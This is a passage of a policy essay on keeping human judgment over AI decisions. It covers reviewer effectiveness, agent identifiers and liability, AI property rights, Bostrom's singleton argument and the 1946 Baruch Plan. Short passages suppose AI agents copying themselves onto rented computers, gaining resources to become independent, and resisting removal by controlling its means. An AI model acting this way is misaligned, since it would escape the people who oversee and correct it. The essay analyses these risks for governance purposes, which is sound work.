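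The wider evidence on human oversight is discouraging. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame to its overseer. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

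A reviewer who improves the decisions of an error-prone AI can worsen those of a more accurate one. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer fixes 500 and spoils 90. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 100.

People also need practice to keep their skills. A 2025 study of Polish clinics found that after doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, they found growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28% before. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed, but if doctors lose skill by relying on AI, they also become worse at supervising it.

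Better design can make human review of AI decisions more effective. Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Regulators could also plant errors for reviewers to catch, just as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. If a lender's reviewers approved most of the planted errors, the lender would have trouble claiming that they were really reviewing the AI's decisions.

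*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI. If the teams that leave most judgments to AI do best, work could drift away from human values even with a person's name on all of it.

Catching errors is only one reason to keep people involved. An applicant may be able to persuade a human reviewer, and a soldier can refuse an order. Neither the reviewer nor the soldier has to be more accurate than a machine, but both need enough time and authority to say no.

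### Why a reserved function costs more each year

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a person spends on approval. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the work, first with a person still giving approval and then with the whole job automated.

| AI's speed compared with a person's | Time with human approval | Time with full automation | How many times longer approval makes the job |
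|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 6 minutes | 10.9 |

If people keep a fraction f of the work and AI is k times as fast as they are, the job takes 1 + f(k − 1) times as long as it would with full automation, so the relative delay grows as AI gets faster. Sunday closing doesn't have this problem, because a shop loses at most one trading day in seven however efficient its rivals become.

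A country that kept human approval would still be much better off than before, since in the last row it does ten hours' work in little more than one. But a rival that dropped approval does the same work in six minutes. The country's share of the world economy could therefore shrink even while its citizens prospered, as with the two blocs whose growth rates differed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people have the least influence.

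How much help a country needs from others to reserve decisions for humans depends on the function. A country that insists on human judges won't lose its criminal trials to foreign courts, and it can require foreign lenders to get a licence before they lend to its citizens. It is much less protected from foreign competition if it reserves decisions in scientific research, export industries or war. In those areas it needs partners who accept the same limit, and probably trade measures or inspections. A government acting alone would do best to start with courts, policing, elections and public benefits, where people's influence over the state also matters most.

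Governments can also reduce the delay a reservation causes by having people check only a random sample of jobs. If they checked one in a hundred, the average slowdown in the last row would fall from a factor of about eleven to 1.1. Sampling can reveal a pattern of bad decisions, but it doesn't help an applicant whose file isn't checked.

### Rules for AI systems that act for themselves

Reserving some functions for people doesn't settle what AI may do in the others. Some systems already make purchases, write to strangers and hire other services with little supervision. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI agents identifiers, so that anyone dealing with one could find out what it was and who was responsible for it. Like a car's number plate, an identifier helps trace the person responsible but doesn't ensure good behaviour. The people with most to hide will try to avoid identifiers,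 so banks and websites would have to refuse agents without them.

The owner must also be answerable for what the agent does. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The principle is harder to apply if an agent copies itself onto rented computers, or if its owner is a shell company with no money. Requiring a deposit or insurance before an agent may operate would help with owners that have no money.

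Governments could also stop AI systems from owning property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. A ban on ownership would probably hinder competitors much less than requiring human approval, because, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes, competition gives people no obvious reason to let AI keep the money. A person can compete just as hard by owning everything and letting AI manage it unsupervised. But for the same reason, the ban would do little to preserve human judgment. It could also be evaded, since software can control a cryptocurrency wallet without opening a bank account.

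The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts and own property, because a system that gains from trade has a reason to keep the peace. Mohseni replies that this works only while trade with people is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Property rights might therefore make the transition safer but also give AI the resources to become independent sooner.

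### Handovers worth allowing

Refusing to hand work over to AI can also hurt people. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, without a significant rise in false alarms. A rule reserving all of that reading for radiologists would have left some cancers undetected. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to give decisions to more capable AI whose goals really matched theirs.

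This argument is strongest where people can measure the results and take the work back if they get worse. Both conditions hold for reading mammograms, because doctors eventually learn who had cancer, and hospitals can return to the old method as long as they keep enough trained staff. The argument is weaker for an army or a court, where people may disagree about what a good result is, and a system that turned against them might control the means of removing it.

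Many functions can be split between AI and people. The lenders could let AI approve loans immediately and have people decide only the applications it recommends refusing. If that were one application in five, reviewers could spend five times as long on each. Most applicants would get their money sooner, and those facing refusal could still argue their case to a person.

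## Placing all competitors under a single authority

Treaties, tariffs, taxes and company pledges all leave some competitor free to stay out, so a country that requires human reviewers to decide loan refusals can still lose business to one that doesn't. A single authority over every competitor would prevent this, because no lender could win customers by dropping its reviewers and no government could attract lenders by repealing the rule.

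### Why a local refusal to compete may fail

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that under certain conditions only a single authority over all competitors could stop competition from destroying what people value. He first considers whether evolution will keep producing good things because it has so far, and thinks the record is weak evidence. Even if life almost always died out before producing intelligent beings, any that did arise would look back on an unbroken run of success. And even if past progress was no accident, it could stop.

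Bostrom imagines two ways competition might go wrong. In one, minds copied onto computers start renting skills such as arithmetic from specialised programs. Those that keep doing this thinking themselves lose out to those that rent everything. The result could be a rich, complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only dull work, because jokes, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete.

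These pleasures may have survived until now partly as ways to show off health, wealth or wit. But there are less wasteful ways to prove these qualities. Bostrom points out that lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits and Rolex watches.

From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Some worthwhile ways of living may compete less well than the alternatives.
2. If so, selection will shrink their share of the world's people and resources, even if most people start out living that way.
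3. Nobody can reliably prevent the more competitive ways of living from appearing. Careful copying could stop random errors in digital minds, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to get ahead.
4. The remaining option is to change what succeeds, for example by taxing the competitive way of living and subsidising the worthwhile one.
5. A country that does this alone will grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection will start again between countries.
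6. Only an authority without rivals can therefore keep such a policy going.

Lending illustrates the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose, as before, that half of a country's lenders have reviewers and would grow by 10% a year, while the rest would grow by 20%. Each year the government takes 5% of the faster group's size and gives it to the slower one. Both groups then grow by 15%, and the lenders with reviewers keep half the market. But in a neighbouring country, where no lender has reviewers, lending grows by 20%. If the two countries start out equal, the first country's share of their combined lending falls to about 40% after ten years and 11% after fifty. Its government might foresee this and drop the policy much earlier.

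Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value a worthwhile life would pay for it themselves. More productive rivals might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, their own values might drift over the generations, and each might leave others to pay for preserving such lives.

The conclusion depends on the first step, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that step true or false. The argument is a warning about what would follow if living worthwhile lives turned out to put competitors at a disadvantage.

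### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls an authority without rivals a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory.

A singleton could be a world government (democratic or dictatorial), an extremely powerful AI system, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify, however, if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

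A singleton could leave most of life unregulated. Bostrom suggests it might ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent, limit what others may own, enforce property rights and subsidise worthwhile activities. It could tolerate many agents that had no worthwhile lives of their own, since they might benefit others as other species benefit people, and intervene only if they threatened to crowd out the rest.

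The definition of a singleton is so broad that "only a singleton could do it" is less radical than it sounds. The claim means roughly that coordination has to cover everyone and must not break down. An alliance could achieve that without a single world leader, though it would still be extremely hard.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage. The first two could be singletons in Bostrom's sense.

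Multilateral coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Enforcement would be harder with AI, because a secret project is much harder to notice than a boat in the wrong place.

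Countries could also deposit money that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi cites a 2015 contest as a reason for caution about shared machines. Programmers wrote software that looked honest but could be fooled when checking dismantled nuclear weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

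Competitors don't need an agreement if defense is much easier than attack. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers' ships couldn't reach them. A community that could protect itself that easily could ignore how fast its rivals grew. Bostrom would regard this as only a partial success, because the rivals could still take all the resources nobody yet owned.

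If an unchosen future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, if neither).

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 70%, 60% and 70%. Multiplying them gives about 29%. Assadi adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 10%, the bound falls to about 26%.

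This is a lower bound because even a world government might fail to choose the future, either by declining to intervene or by collapsing. Assadi notes that a government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Assadi uses the formula to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, but that confidence can be spread across the conditions. Someone who thought each condition 79% likely to hold, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound below 1%. The formula also counts pleasant futures that nobody chose, so it doesn't give a minimum probability of disaster.

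### The atomic plan of 1946

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments seriously discussed putting nuclear technology under a single authority. The US State Department sought advice from a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, whose members included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes what they proposed and why it failed.

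The consultants thought that banning bombs and sending inspectors would not be enough. Many steps in producing nuclear fuel are the same for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. National programmes would also keep countries competing and make them suspicious of each other.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore started from the principle that nations must not carry out intrinsically dangerous activities themselves. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the production plants and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run safer reactors and do other research under licence. The plan would remove the need to judge intentions, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore.

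The authority would have no bombs of its own. The consultants estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that time to respond, if necessary by going to war with ordinary weapons.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan to let countries or private owners keep their mines under the authority's control, and he added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments, apparently because they thought them unworkable.

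Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, but never specified when that would be. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

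That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union later vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and the talks ended that November.

Dafoe thinks Baruch distorted the original plan and argued for it badly. The dispute over the veto gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to refuse, but Gromyko also called international ownership, the centre of the original plan, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". A better negotiator might have kept the talks going without overcoming that objection.

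Both governments also had deeper reasons to refuse what the other wanted. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, so the United States depended heavily on the bomb. Soviet leaders feared that foreign officials would discover their country's weaknesses, and they were already developing their own bomb. Some Americans thought they had plenty of time to insist on their own terms. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, while two scientific advisers had correctly estimated three or four.

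One failure at the start of the Cold War can't show that every such plan would fail, but this one failed despite some unusual advantages. The danger was obvious, only one country had the weapon, and governments had just created the United Nations to keep the peace. The proposed authority would also have controlled only one technology, whereas Bostrom's singleton would need to control much more and would probably meet more resistance.

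### When nobody outside can correct a mistake

A bad national government can lose a war, lose people to emigration, or face a revolution by citizens who have seen better lives abroad. Bostrom warns that none of these corrections would work against a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable because it could stop all change without falling behind anyone, and its rulers would have no outside example of a better life.

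Suppose an authority has a 5% chance of becoming tyrannical in each generation. If people have a 50% chance per generation of overthrowing a tyranny, they will live under one about 9% of the time in the long run. If they can never overthrow it, the chance that they are living under one is 40% after ten generations and 92% after fifty. The chance of a tyranny arising in any one generation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether people can overthrow it.

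AI could make such permanence more feasible. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, could copy a set of values without error, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. This might protect good values from erosion for a very long time, but it could also preserve mistaken ones. If people in 1800 had locked in their views on slavery or the rights of women, later generations could not have corrected them.

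*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might seize power. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A single authority over AI would largely do the opposite, unless its members divided control of the machines.

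### Decay, competence and war

Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that many large systems decay with age. Programmers keep adding to old software until changing one part breaks another, and eventually somebody replaces it. Laws grow more tangled, older companies grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries with many competing firms usually keep improving, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it or push it to reform.

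Hanson also raises more familiar worries about a single authority. Without outside threats, politicians would be freer to fight over spoils and suppress dissent. Conflicts between very different populations could turn into rebellion, and a single bad decision could affect everyone. Hanson sees early signs of global government in the informal agreement among elites, who increasingly adopt similar policies in areas such as medicine, finance and nuclear power.

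The comparison with software and empires is suggestive, but Hanson leaves open whether global institutions would decay in the same way. If they did, a global government might be less permanent than Caplan fears. It could decay until it collapsed, which would let competition return, perhaps after a terrible period of misrule.

A more competent world government might be worse, because the efficiency that protected it from decay would also make its mistakes harder to escape. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world government that chose its policies through futarchy, his proposal to let people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If its goal was to survive as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at stopping rivals while humanity drifted comfortably towards extinction.

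Another post on Overcoming Bias predicts that the first attempt at world government will probably end badly and put many people off the idea. It advises supporters to work on better methods of governing first.

Trying to create a singleton could also start a war. Bostrom thinks war is most likely if one country or group tries to impose a singleton while others still have significant power. Even a peaceful offer might frighten a country that expected to be outvoted forever, because after joining it might never be able to refuse anything again. Assadi describes a similar problem in peace talks, where a country may reject a fair division of disputed land because the stronger side could use its share to demand more.

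Assadi suggests measuring how tractable value erosion is by how many percentage points a serious effort would take off the risk. If, for example, an effort to create a world government reduced the risk of value erosion from 20% to 17% but added a 4% risk of permanent tyranny, it would probably do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, but Assadi suspects the reduction would be small and thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

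### Who decides which values to protect

A singleton that rewarded worthwhile lives would have to decide which lives were worthwhile. Bostrom lists humour, love, art, sport and parenting among the things that give human life meaning, but doubts the value of chasing fashion. Many fashion designers would disagree, and under Bostrom's proposal the singleton's decision could determine how much tax they pay.

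The same problem arises with the lenders, because some applicants would rather have a cheaper loan than a human reviewer they can argue with. As long as countries set their own rules, some can require reviewers and others can leave the choice to customers. A world authority could preserve this variety only by letting lenders without reviewers compete somewhere, and it would then have to stop them from taking over the market everywhere else.

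Dafoe uses the term "constitution design" for the related problem of how the developer of a superintelligence should arrange control over it and share what it produces. The problem is urgent because the first people to control a superintelligence could write the rules for everyone who came later.

Assadi gives three reasons why people's values might become more alike. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, which better research could settle. There may be moral truths for people to discover, as there are truths in physics. Or people might reach similar conclusions if they all thought carefully enough about what they already valued. None of these is certain, and the last two depend on unsolved questions in philosophy.

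Agreement would also make an authority less necessary, because people with the same goals find it easier to cooperate. If their values stayed far apart, an authority would be more useful for preventing destructive competition, but its choice of what to protect would be more of an imposition. This is a reason to start with things that people with very different values need, such as physical safety and the freedom to criticise the government. Some people oppose even these, and protecting nothing else would leave much of what Bostrom values exposed to competition.

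### Safeguards that reopen the competition

An authority could have a narrow remit, such as controlling only the largest AI training runs. This would limit its power over people's lives and the number of things it could get wrong. Hanson also wonders whether simple, modular institutions might decay less. But a narrow remit would stop the race only in the area it covers. Countries that couldn't race to train larger models might race to let existing ones run their armies.

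The boundary can also be wrong. The 1946 consultants wanted to let countries use nuclear fuel that had been treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. Wu reports that, 25 years later, nobody had shown that the treatment worked in practice. An authority therefore needs some power to redraw its boundaries, which makes it harder to keep its remit narrow.

Dividing power makes abuse harder but can also block necessary action. Suppose five members run an authority, and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging any proposal.

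| Votes needed to act | Chance of blocking a justified action | Chance of approving an abusive one |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 6% | 6% |

Baruch had to choose whether to keep the veto. Keeping it would have let a violator protect itself, but removing it meant asking the Soviet Union to trust a body in which it expected to lose most votes. Members can share decisions without reopening the competition if none of them can act without the others. But if they keep separate control over armies or data centres, a member that dislikes a decision can ignore it and start racing again.

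An expiry date would end a good authority as well as a bad one. Members would know the date and prepare for it, so competition could resume years before it. It would be safer to put expiry dates on particular laws and officials' terms while keeping the limit on competition in force. People could then replace their rulers and revise the rules, but they would still rely on the authority to hold honest elections.

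A country's right to leave is the safeguard most likely to defeat the purpose of a single authority. If a departing country could take its chips and researchers, the remaining members might have to restart their own programmes to keep up. The 1946 plan tried to prevent this by taking dangerous plants out of national control, but every plant would still have stood on some country's territory. The commission later proposed that a treaty fix how plants and stockpiles were spread around the world, so that no country could gain a military advantage by seizing the ones nearby.

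A single authority could give individuals a right to move without restarting the competition. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it. People could then escape a bad local government, and their departure would show that something was wrong, but they couldn't escape a bad law that applied everywhere.
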